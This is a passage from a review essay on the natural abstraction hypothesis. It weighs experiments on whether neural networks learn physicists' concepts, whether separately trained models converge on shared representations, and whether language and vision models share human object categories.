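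The network did badly on our own solar system even though the researchers had rescaled each planet's forces to remove the effect of its mass. Without that rescaling, the test might seem unfair, because a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same orbit, so the network could infer almost nothing about a planet's mass from its orbit. The network also failed when the researchers trained it on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move.

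Vafa and colleagues also gave each of three language models from 2025 a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the force at the others. Most of the estimates were poor. The researchers didn't tell the models that the ten values were forces, so the models may have known Newton's law without recognising that it applied.

The board game Othello gives a clearer example of what a network learns instead of the underlying state. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict legal moves from records of games, then fine-tuned them to output the position on the board. The networks often output a wrong position that had the same legal moves as the real one. This fits Nayebi's theorem, under which an agent needs to remember only the distinctions that its tasks depend on.

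Still, the Othello transformer had learned a good deal about the board. With enough fine-tuning, it could tell whether black or white had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for an identical network that hadn't been trained on Othello. But with only 100 examples of a new task, it was no better than the untrained network at giving the same answer for different move sequences that led to the same board. Its information about the board was not in a form that let it learn new facts about the board quickly.

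The orbit network also seems to have relied on shortcuts. This is evidence against the idea that accurate prediction is enough to produce the physicist's concepts. It is weaker evidence against Wentworth's version of the hypothesis, which is about systems with general-purpose abilities, because this network had learned only one task.

### Kepler or Newton?

Part of the failure came from the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. The network began with an unrelated random code for every bin, so the codes held no information about which bins were next to each other. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the codes after training and found that the best weighted sum of their numbers explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. That map of space is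 too rough to give the accurate distances that any calculation of gravity needs. But the network predicted orbits so well that its later layers may have computed finer positions, in which case the poor map may not be the whole explanation.

Finer bins made the map harder to learn. In a simpler experiment with waves, doubling the number of bins made the map's error about 2.5 times larger, while doubling the data made it about 2.2 times smaller. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network plain numbers instead of bins. They also added noise to the positions it trained on, so that it would learn to tolerate its own small errors. The network then learned to fit an ellipse to each orbit, as Johannes Kepler had done decades before Newton. They report that forces appeared inside the network only when they also limited its input to the recent past.

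Newton's theory explains why this should matter. If a planet is at *r*<sub>now</sub> and was at *r*<sub>before</sub> one step earlier, its next position is approximately

*r*<sub>next</sub> ≈ 2*r*<sub>now</sub> − *r*<sub>before</sub> + *a*(Δ*t*)<sup>2</sup>

where *a* is the acceleration due to gravity and Δ*t* is the length of the step. The first two terms give the place the planet would reach if it kept going in a straight line. Suppose the sun is at (0, 0), and a planet on a circular orbit has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). In a straight line it would go on to (1.020, 0.199), but gravity pulls it 0.040 towards the sun, so it arrives at (0.980, 0.199). A network that sees only the last two positions has to work out this pull. One that sees half the orbit can fit an ellipse and follow it round, and has no use for a force.

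So the same data can lead a network to Kepler's concepts or Newton's, depending on how far back its input extends. This supports the view in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* that the learner's constraints help determine its concepts. But neither result is alien, since people have used both descriptions. For a single planet, each can be calculated from the other, so the network that fits ellipses has an equivalent set of variables rather than a shortcut.

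For a single planet, the ellipse is arguably the more natural concept. Any stretch of the orbit determines the size and shape of the whole ellipse, while the force changes from moment to moment. Force is more useful for someone who also wants to predict the motion of falling apples and spacecraft, but neither group's training data included those. We don't know whether a general-purpose network trained to predict all of these would find forces without a limit on its memory.

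### Separately trained "AI scientists"

Physicists have two standard ways to describe most mechanical systems. One uses the Hamiltonian and the other uses the Lagrangian. In simple cases, the Hamiltonian is a system's kinetic energy plus its potential energy, and the Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Each has its own rule for calculating how the system will move, and for a weight on a spring the two rules give the same answer. Because the Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian combine the same two quantities differently, they are a good test of whether separately trained networks settle on the same one.

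Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, designed a network that could learn either. For each system, the network learns one function of position and velocity, then predicts the acceleration as a weighted sum of 172 expressions, most of which come from that function's derivatives. They trained up to 1,000 of these networks, which differed only in their random starting numbers.

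Over 90% of the networks trained on just a spring or a pendulum learned something closer to the Hamiltonian than to the Lagrangian. The networks shifted towards the Lagrangian as the researchers added harder systems, such as gravity and a spring moving at close to the speed of light. For a double pendulum, a fit based on the Lagrangian scored 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.73 for one based on the Hamiltonian.

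The networks' theories also became simpler. One network used 42 expressions to describe a spring, though one would have been enough, and most of the 42 were nearly the same quantity written in different ways. As the researchers added physical systems, the networks used fewer expressions, and some that had failed on easy systems began to succeed. This supports Wentworth's condition that a learning system needs a wide range of tasks before we can expect its concepts to converge.

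The shift to the Lagrangian is weaker evidence that nature favours one description. Fu and colleagues described every system by its positions and velocities, but the Hamiltonian rule needs momentum. Near the speed of light, momentum is no longer proportional to velocity, so the rule gives wrong answers. They acknowledge that their choice of coordinates put the Hamiltonian at a disadvantage. This can't be the whole explanation, because the shift began with gravity, where momentum was still proportional to velocity. But different inputs might well have led to a different description.

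"Do Two AI Scientists Agree?" concludes that they do, partly because the main pattern of activity was strongly correlated across 50 networks trained on the same system. For the simple systems, though, this pattern mostly matched the true acceleration, which every network had learned to output. The correlation shows that the networks agreed on the answer, but not that they reached it by the same theory. Many of the learned functions also fell near the boundary between the Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian, which is evidence against the claim that concepts form a discrete set. The networks found descriptions equivalent to the physicist's, but they chose from a list of expressions that physicists had written.

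### Models of molecules and materials

The AI scientists were nearly identical networks. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models that differed far more. Some took a molecule as a string of letters and symbols, and others took the position of each atom in space. The set also included protein models and general-purpose language models. The researchers gave different models the same structures and compared the resulting representations with several measures, chiefly one similar to neighbour overlap.

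Models that used strings as input agreed with models that used atomic positions, and some of these pairs agreed more than any pair of language and vision models in earlier work. Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones were more similar to the best one. The models needed an estimated five or so independent numbers to describe a set of small molecules and about ten to describe the most varied sets, with similar estimates across most designs. This fits the claim in premise 1 that a small summary is enough.

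Some of the agreement has less interesting causes. The researchers compared the last layer before each model's output, so models that predict energy should look more alike as their predictions approach the same correct values. This can't explain the agreement with the string models, which were never trained on energies. But a string specifies which atoms a molecule contains and how they are connected, and for these small molecules that accounts for most of the information in the atoms' positions.

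High agreement can also mean that models have lost much the same information. When the researchers tested materials models on large molecules unlike their training data, nearly all of them predicted badly, yet their representations were more alike, by the measures of overall arrangement, than on familiar materials. A similarity score is therefore evidence of a shared concept only if the models also predict well.

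One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules accurately, but its representation had little in common with those of the other accurate models. It did much worse than one of those models on a more varied test, so its representation may have worked only for a narrow range of molecules. On familiar materials, two models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than two with the same design but different training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current materials models are still limited by their data and haven't reached a universal representation of matter.

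Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that these models had discovered the concepts of chemistry, because people had already described the molecules in terms of atoms. The similarity scores also can't distinguish a chemist's variables from mixtures of them. At most, the better models have found roughly equivalent ways to organise the information in those descriptions.

### Does physics have a single set of concepts to find?

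The experiments compare networks with physics as people know it. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that physics itself has no single set of concepts that every observer must reach. Apart from its claim about human-made data, the essay bases this argument on how physicists summarise detail, how their theories fit together and how they make observations.

Entropy is its main example of a summary that depends on the observer. To calculate the entropy of a gas, physicists count the microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale. Because positions and velocities vary continuously, physicists must first divide the possibilities into cells, and in classical physics nothing about the gas determines the size of a cell. For a fixed amount of gas, though, the choice of size doesn't affect predictions, because they depend only on differences in entropy, and smaller cells add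 the same constant to the entropy of every state.

Wentworth's reply, which he calls "territory-first", begins with the gas rather than the observer. As with the box of bouncing balls, after a short time only the energy, volume and number of molecules are useful for predicting how the gas will behave. An alien could record whether the molecule nearest the door was moving upwards at noon, but a second later that record would be useless for prediction. Which quantities are useful therefore doesn't depend on what an observer chooses to track.

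This answers most of the objection, but someone still has to choose how long "a short time" is. A molecule in air collides billions of times a second, so its velocity soon stops being useful, but a draught can last for a minute. Over several months, gas leaks out of many containers, so even the number of molecules changes. The gas determines how long each quantity stays useful, but the observer's purposes determine which of those periods matters. These periods are like the plateaus that the Telephone Theorem seems to need, but in time rather than distance. The reply also assumes that nobody knows the exact motion of every molecule, which is true of any realistic observer.

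The essay also points out that physicists explain why entropy rises towards the future by assuming the universe began in a state of very low entropy. This assumption helps explain why we find gases that haven't yet reached equilibrium, but it doesn't change which quantities predict a gas's behaviour at equilibrium.

The argument about how theories fit together is harder to dismiss. According to the essay, a theory for one scale doesn't turn smoothly into the theory for the next, so physics is a patchwork. Newton's "mass" and Einstein's, for example, play different roles and only roughly coincide. At everyday speeds, though, the difference is tiny. In the version of relativity where mass increases with speed, the mass of a car travelling at 30 metres per second differs from Newton's value by about 5 parts in 10<sup>15</sup>. An AI that used Einstein's concept could translate it for a driver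 without noticeable error.

Light provides a better example for the essay. Ripples in a swimming pool focus sunlight into bright curves on the floor, and the theory of light rays predicts that these curves are infinitely bright. The wave theory gives a finite brightness and contains the pattern of curves, but physicists need special approximations to extract it. An AI that modelled light only as waves could therefore predict the pattern correctly and still have no ready equivalent of a ray. It would have a reason to develop one if it had to make such predictions quickly, because following rays takes much less computation than calculating waves.

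Another of the essay's examples supports Wentworth better. Light has a temperature even though it contains no molecules, so temperature can't be a single microscopic property. But in a hot, closed oven, the air and the light settle to the same temperature, and an observer can learn it from either. So the separate parts that reveal a natural latent can be made of quite different things.

The essay argues that data always reflect the instruments and theories used to collect them. A camera records the narrow band of light that people can see, at speeds that suit human eyes. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly to look for the Higgs boson, which their theory had predicted, and chose the collision energies based on the theory. Instruments and theories do determine which facts reach an observer, but not what those facts are, since the theory couldn't have made the collisions produce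 a Higgs boson if the particle didn't exist.

The objection is weak for an AI that acts at the same scale as people. A household robot has to predict how cups and doors will move over a few seconds, which requires something equivalent to position, speed and weight. It could still use an unfamiliar but equivalent set of variables, as the networks did with ellipses and Lagrangians, so people might have to translate its concepts before they recognised their own. The objection is much stronger for an AI that controls reactions lasting a millionth of a second, because such an AI would have good reason to track quantities that people have never needed to name.

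## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same representations?

The networks in the physics experiments learned from simulations or tidy descriptions of molecules, but the natural abstraction hypothesis is mainly about systems with broader experience. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, 2024) draws the boldest conclusion from comparisons of such systems. It proposes that networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text, because pictures and text come from the same world. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, a photograph of a lighthouse and the word "lighthouse" are both shadows of the same object.

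A language model that has never processed an image has no input in common with a vision model. If both still represent lighthouses as more similar to piers than to cows, the match between their representations must come from the world, or from the people who took the photographs and wrote the text.

### Pictures and captions

Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. They counted each picture and its caption as the same item, then measured neighbour overlap using each item's ten nearest neighbours.

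Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of models, drawn from three families of language models and five families of vision models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its overlap with the vision models was about 0.85.

The trend is strong, but the overlap is low. The highest score Huh and colleagues reported was about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. No pair could score 1, because a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues left open how much of the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise and how much was real disagreement.

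The trend also depended on which score was used, and the 2026 dispute is largely about why. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that Huh and colleagues themselves saw only "a very weak trend" when they used CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of the inputs.

### Do the distances converge too?

In the experiment by Gröger and colleagues, CKA rose with the language models' capability, with a correlation of 0.86. Correcting for chance lowered this correlation to 0.45 but hardly changed the correlation between capability and neighbour overlap. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no agreement beyond chance. As capability rose, the models agreed more on which pictures were closest to the lighthouse, but not on how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian"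 hypothesis, that networks converge only on which items are near each other.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself could have removed the trend in CKA. The average CKA of two layers after shuffling is

√(*d*<sub>A</sub> *d*<sub>B</sub>) / (*m* − 1)

where *m* is the number of inputs and *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> are the effective numbers of directions in which each layer's activity varies. With 1,024 inputs, two layers that each vary in 200 directions score about 0.2 by chance, and two that vary in 400 directions score about 0.4. Because the correction picks the best match again after every shuffle, the chance level can come from different layers than the original match did.

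Suppose a small language model's best match with a vision model is 0.40 and a large one's is 0.50. The matching layers have a chance level of 0.20 in both cases, but another layer in the large model has a chance level of 0.40.

| Language model | Best match | Corrected by the matching layers' own chance level | Corrected by the highest chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
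| Large | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The large model agrees better with the vision model, but the correction in the last column gives it the lower score. In the first LLaMA family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. Both numbers are imprecise because the family has only four sizes. But when they chose the middle or last layer in advance, the correction didn't change the sign of the trend. I think this reopens the question of whether the overall arrangement converges, but it doesn't show convergence.

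Neighbour overlap avoids the problem because its chance level is the same for every layer. It also ignores some differences that CKA picks up. Squaring every distance in a network turns 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 4 and 9, so each picture keeps the same neighbours, but CKA can fall. Shi and colleagues prove that two idealised learners with different training objectives can differ in this way. Both learn the same facts about which things go together, but one compresses the long distances. Networks with different distances may therefore still treat the same things as similar. The proof covers only a simple model, and their experiments with ordinary trained networks contradicted several of the theory's predictions.

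*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) had already argued that Gröger and colleagues mixed up two differences between their measures. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, the paper used a global score that ignores exact distances. It counted the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the set of links that joins all the pictures into one network with the least total length. This overlap also grew with capability. When the score gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the models, the trend flattened. The paper concluded that structure converges, locally and globally, much more than distance does.

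Both parts of this conclusion need qualifying. A minimum spanning tree must include the link from each picture to its nearest neighbour, since swapping a longer link for that one would otherwise shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining shared links exceeded chance but showed no clear trend with size. So the tree is mostly another measure of nearest neighbours. The tests of distance were also very strict. In the middle of the three main settings used by You and colleagues, a shared link counts for only 0.37 if its lengths in the two models differ by 1%, and for less than 0.0001 if they differ by 10%. Two models could therefore fail this test even if their distances roughly matched.

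### How fine is the agreement?

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap between vision and language models' nearest neighbours collapsed on larger sets of pictures unless the number of neighbours was increased in proportion. Koepke and colleagues inferred that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the change of scale. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 pictures, but the closest 0.001% of a million. Finding the ten closest pictures in a million is much harder, and a caption such as "lighthouse in Brittany" rarely contains enough detail to do it. Two models could both place lighthouses near piers and still differ in which two lighthouses they place closest together.

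Language models show a similar pattern when compared with each other. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, ranked all pairs of sentences by distance in each of 16 models and correlated the rankings between models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all sentence pairs, but about 0.10 over only those pairs in which one sentence was among the other's closest 0.5%. Some drop is expected because the distances between nearby sentences differ little, so a little noise can reorder them.

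This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Gröger and colleagues that only local agreement survives. They asked which kind of agreement grows as models improve, while Wu and Khosla asked which kind is higher in a given pair of models. Broad agreement could be high in weak and strong models alike, while local agreement is lower but rises as models improve.

Coarse agreement between networks is some evidence that they share concepts. People can share the concept of a lighthouse without agreeing on which two lighthouses are most alike. But finer distinctions can matter a great deal when someone gives an AI an instruction. Two models could have broadly similar representations of language and still differ on where persuading someone becomes pressuring him.

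### Untrained networks

Networks with random weights can score as more similar than trained ones, which makes all these scores harder to interpret. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, then repeated this with untrained versions of the same models. The average CKA was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for the untrained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Chance would give an overlap below 0.01, so the high dimension of the layers can't explain the agreement. Usama and Chang concluded that training drives models apart from a similar starting point, and that much of the agreement comes from their shared architecture.

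The result shows why researchers need untrained networks as a control as well as shuffled data. A score can be far above the shuffled level and still be below the score for two untrained networks.

But a score measures only how much two networks agree, not what they agree about. Two people who can't read might sort a library by the size and colour of the books and agree almost perfectly. Two scholars sorting it by subject would agree less, because they would differ over books such as a history of medicine. Learning to read would have lowered their agreement while giving them concepts in common. Untrained language models are probably like the people who can't read. Each assigns a random code to every word and mixes the codes of the words in a problem fairly evenly, so problems that share many words produce similar activity in any such network. Training tends to move models away from this arrangement,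 and it could move them in partly the same direction.

The comparison also seems to depend on which layers are compared. In the same paper, CKA between models reached 0.944 in the middle layers, which is above the average for untrained models. The lower average of 0.612 must include layers that agree much less. A fairer test would compare trained and untrained networks layer by layer, after removing any similarity that the wording of the problems can explain.

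The result also doesn't explain the agreement between pictures and captions. Usama and Chang compared only language models, which all received the same text. An untrained vision model and an untrained language model receive different inputs, and no pattern of pixels corresponds to a shared word. The objection is therefore weaker against the original evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, although the same control with untrained models would still be useful there.

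### What do language models agree about?

Wu and Khosla varied the sentences given to both models. The correlation between the models was still 0.31 for lists of made-up words. Shared meaning can hardly explain this, so the models probably responded in similar ways to spelling and length. The correlation was higher for lists of real words and higher still for real sentences, so meaning and grammar also contribute.

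In other tests, one model received the original sentences and the other received altered versions. Rewording the sentences without changing their meaning lowered the correlation from 0.47 to 0.44. Scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. Replacing sentences such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle" lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. But when "The president advised the doctor" became "The doctor advised the president", the correlation hardly changed.

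The models may still represent who advised whom. The score covers thousands of pairs of sentences, most of them on unrelated subjects, and reversing the roles changes a sentence's representation very little compared with the difference between a sentence about presidents and one about bicycles. The result does show that this kind of agreement can be almost the same whether or not the models agree about who did what, a distinction that an AI needs in order to follow instructions.

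Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied how context changes a word's representation. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in prompts about topics such as feelings or typical situations, then measured how far and in which direction each word's representation moved. The movements varied from word to word in a pattern that was similar across models.

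Their best test was whether one model's pattern could predict another's:

1. Set aside a fifth of the words, including, say, "knife".
2. In the first model, find the remaining words that move most like "knife" when the prompt turns to feelings. These might be "razor" and "scissors".
3. In the second model, average the movements of "razor" and "scissors", giving more weight to closer matches.
4. Compare the result with how "knife" actually moves in the second model.

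The predictions of both the size and the direction of the movement were consistently better than those from shuffled weights. This result is harder to attribute to shared wording, because the prompt is the same for every word. It also goes beyond similarity at a single moment, which matters because a useful concept has to respond sensibly to context.

Hu and colleagues compared 16 models with the most capable one they had. Similarity to that model in the pattern of movement correlated at 0.779 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, but only at 0.314 with model size. This fits the idea that models converge as they become more capable, but they acknowledge that more capable models may also have better training data. All the models learned from text, and the tests were only in English, so the common pattern could come from English writing rather than from the things it describes.

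### Individual features and circuits

Before comparing whole layers of large models, many researchers looked for matching parts in different networks. Yixuan Li and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained several image networks from different random starting points and found that only some of the learned features recurred reliably. Chris Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described neurons in several vision networks that respond to curves. They conjectured that networks generally form similar features and circuits (groups of connected neurons that carry out a particular computation).

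Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, can learn different methods. Some place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. Others average the two numbers' positions and work out the answer from the midpoint. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could determine which method it learned. Gavin McCracken and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that such solutions are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Whether the networks solve the problem the same way therefore depends on how detailed the description is. Someone who wanted to read the answer from a particular neuron would still need to know which version the network had learned.

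Bangachev and colleagues looked for shared features in much larger models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a short list of active features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. A picture of a lighthouse might activate features for towers, coasts and lights. The activity of vision and language models often matched more closely after this rewriting than before. The researchers explain this by proposing that capable models detect the same attributes in an object, but give them different strengths and store them in different directions. Objects with many attributes in common would then be close together in both models, so the models could have the same neighbours for each object even if the distances differed.

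If this explanation is correct, it is the most favourable result here for premise 2, because networks would share individual features as well as the overall arrangement. But Bangachev and colleagues used the features to calculate how similar objects were to each other, then compared those similarities between models. They didn't match each feature in one model with a counterpart in the other, so the models could group the same objects together using different dictionaries of features.

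They also found that language models and other text models agree more about common English words than rare ones. The disagreement was roughly proportional to 1/√*f*, where *f* is the word's frequency, as it would be if it came from ordinary sampling error. A word 100 times rarer would therefore have ten times as much disagreement. This suggests that the models would agree more about rare words if they had more data. It also means that agreement depends on how often people write about a thing, which may have little to do with how many traces it leaves in the world.

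### Is this the sameness that premise 2 needs?

Capable networks group things in similar ways, even when their designs and kinds of input differ, and the more capable the networks are, the more their representations place the same things near each other. This supports part of premise 2. If lighthouses are close together in a network's representation and far from most other things, a person could probably train a simple probe to recognise them from a few examples. A network that merely stored its data would not make this easier.

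But premise 2 requires a form people could recognise, and neighbour overlap is the same whether a network encodes a gear's speed and temperature or their sum and difference. The sparse autoencoders could help solve this problem, but only if researchers go on to match the individual features across networks.

Finding that two networks have similar neighbours also doesn't establish what their internal states refer to. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply to networks a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a state becomes active when a dog appears, but also when a horse appears in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent anything that looks a certain way. Two networks could both have a state that responds like this, so comparing them wouldn't show which interpretation is right.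 Landau and Keren argue that we also have to look at how the rest of the system uses the state. If the network then predicts barking, "dog" is the better interpretation.

There is little evidence on how networks use the representations they share. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Some of this drop is expected, since the last layers have to produce each model's own output. Usama and Chang also trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common result. Deleting the directions that the probes relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers. Because the probes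 did only slightly better than guessing, this is weak evidence about shared concepts in general, but it is a reminder that networks can share information without relying on it.

So the similarity shown so far between separately trained networks is real but weaker than premise 2 needs. A stronger test would be to intervene on the same feature in several networks, including some trained without human-made data, and check whether their predictions change in the same way.

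## Do AI systems share human categories, and is human-made data the reason?

Premise 3 is that human concepts summarise what the world redundantly encodes. Testing it requires comparing networks with people, because two networks that agree with each other may both differ from people. Researchers have mostly made this comparison with everyday objects, using tasks that psychologists designed for human volunteers.

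### The odd one out

Suppose you ask people which is the odd one out of a dog, a cow and a piece of cheese. Some pick the cheese because the other two are animals. Others pick the dog because cheese comes from cows. With enough answers, you can work out which similarities matter to people, and how much, without asking anyone to define a category.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put questions like this to two AI models. ChatGPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw pictures of them. The 1,854 objects make about 1.06 billion possible groups of three, so the researchers sampled about 4.7 million and compared the models' answers with a human set of the same size. They looked for the dimensions behind the answers as follows:

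1. Give every object a score of zero or more on each of several unnamed dimensions.
2. For any two objects, multiply their scores on each dimension and add up the products. The total is their similarity.
3. Predict that the most similar pair will usually stay together, leaving the third object out.
4. Adjust the scores until the predictions fit the answers as well as possible.

For example, suppose the dog scores 2 and 0 on two dimensions, the cow 1 and 1, and the cheese 0 and 2. The cow has a similarity of 2 to each of the others, while the dog and the cheese have a similarity of 0 to each other. The method predicts that 47% of people will leave out the cheese, 47% the dog and 6% the cow. Someone who looked at the highest-scoring objects on each dimension might name the first dimension "animals" and the second "food".

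People do disagree in this way, which limits how well any method can predict their answers. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that researchers asked 25 people about each of 1,000 triplets and calculated that the best possible guess would match a person's answer only about 67% of the time.

Du and colleagues came close to this limit with only 66 dimensions. The dimensions from the human answers predicted 64.1% of new human answers. Gemini's dimensions predicted 63.4% of its new answers and ChatGPT's predicted 56.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Several dimensions appeared in all three sets, including animals, food, electronics and transport. When a simple program used the dimensions to sort 1,112 of the objects into 18 categories, it was right 87% of the time with the human dimensions, 83% with ChatGPT's and 78% with Gemini's. Both models therefore distinguished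 the broad categories nearly as well as people did, without having been asked to sort the objects.

A model's answers may look more human than its internal activity. Du and colleagues could examine the internal activity of two open models. For Qwen2-VL, which processes pictures and text, the similarities inferred from its answers correlated with the human ones at 0.70, but the similarities in its internal activity correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which processes only text, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. A model trained on human writing may be able to predict which answer a person would give, much as Wentworth's quantum-field simulator could pass an exam by predicting the grader. The gap could also mean that plain distance is a poor measure of how Qwen2-VL uses its internal activity.

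### Text and pictures leave out different things

The human answers had dimensions for white, red, black, tubular and spherical things. The two chatbots' answers lacked these and had narrower groups instead, such as headwear, livestock and frozen treats. People can recognise headwear, but they seem to treat it as part of a broader category when they judge similarity.

A network trained on pictures had the opposite bias. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, gave the same task to VGG-16, an image classifier, using 24,102 pictures of the same 1,854 objects. From each set of three pictures, they paired the two that produced the most similar activity in the network and counted the third as its odd one out. Two raters then judged whether each dimension was about what objects look like or what they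 are. The human dimensions were mostly about what objects are. Many of the network's were about appearance, such as roundness or greenness, or mixed the two, as in "green and organic". Four other image networks had a similar bias. VGG-16 had learned from photographs that people sorted into 1,000 named categories, so training on human labels wasn't enough to make it weigh what objects are as heavily as people do.

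A third gap concerns the body. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words on scales that thousands of people had already used. Some scales covered emotion or how easily a word brings an image to mind. Others covered the senses, such as how much you experience a flower by smelling it, or movement, such as how much you experience it by moving your torso.

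Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, but in only 4 of 24 on sensory scales and 2 of 20 on movement scales. Models also trained on images were closer to people on vision-related scales, though these models differed from the text-only ones in other ways too.

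All three gaps match what the training data leaves out. Text rarely mentions that snow is white or which muscles a person uses to pick a flower, because readers already know. Photographs show an object's colour and shape well but show much less about what it is for. This fits premise 2, because no learner can use information it never receives. It also means a model's concepts depend partly on what people wrote down or photographed.

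### Robins, penguins and compression

In the 1970s, psychologists asked people to rate how typical various items were of their categories. People rate a robin, for example, as a much more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) combined three of these studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared the human categories with the representations in more than 40 language models. They clustered items that a model represented similarly, then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories. On their main scale, where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layers.

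This agreement came from training. Shani and colleagues followed one model from early in its training, and its score rose from near zero to about 0.45 over the first 100,000 steps. The agreement therefore can't be a side effect of the network's design, unlike some of the similarity that Usama and Chang found between untrained language models.

But a model doesn't need to be very capable to find these categories. Word2Vec and GloVe, much older and simpler methods that represent each word based on which words appear near it, scored close to modern language models. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. The broad human categories must therefore be easy to recover from patterns in human writing.

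The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. For most models the correlation was below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. The models could separate birds from furniture but didn't rank birds from typical to unusual as people do. This is a rather crude test, because the distance between two words' representations also reflects how people use the words. Writers might mention that a penguin is a bird because it is an unusual one.

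Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress information aggressively while people keep more of its meaning. They scored each way of grouping the items by

*L* = *I*(*X*;*C*) + β*D*

where a lower score is better. *I*(*X*;*C*) is the mutual information between an item and its group. For eight animals in two groups of four, it is 1 bit, and if each animal has a group of its own, it is 3 bits. *D* is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and β, which they set to 1, determines how much *D* counts. The models' clusters always had a lower *L* than the human categories.

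This result was almost guaranteed. The clustering method, k-means, searches for groups with a small *D*, and the distances had to come from the models' representations because the human studies recorded none. If a model places the penguin nearer to the seal than to the robin, k-means can group it with the seal, while the human category "bird" has to include it and gets a worse score. Human categories could therefore be excellent summaries of real birds and still score worse. The result is weak evidence against premise 3, and the low typicality scores are better evidence of a mismatch.

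### Which design choices make a model more human-like?

If human-like concepts come from human-made data, the choice of data should matter more than the design of the network. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 open models on 128 objects. They asked each model which of two objects was more similar to a third, and used 35,000 answers per model to place the objects on a 30-dimensional map. They rotated, shifted and rescaled this map to fit the human map as closely as possible, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained. Like the scores for comparing networks, this score can't detect whether a model mixes two human dimensions.

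Instruction tuning, which is extra training on examples of how to respond to requests, was the strongest predictor of a good match, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' other differences. Models with wider layers and models that could take in longer texts also did better. The size of the attention heads, which the paper's abstract emphasises, had no significant effect after this adjustment. Training on images as well as text didn't help, and after the adjustment it predicted a slightly worse match, though few of the models were trained on images.

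The effect of instruction tuning has at least two explanations. The training examples reflect what people want from an answer, so they could make a model's concepts more human. Or they could just make the model better at answering the question. A model without instruction tuning might represent lions and banjos much as people do, yet respond to a question about them by continuing it with irrelevant text.

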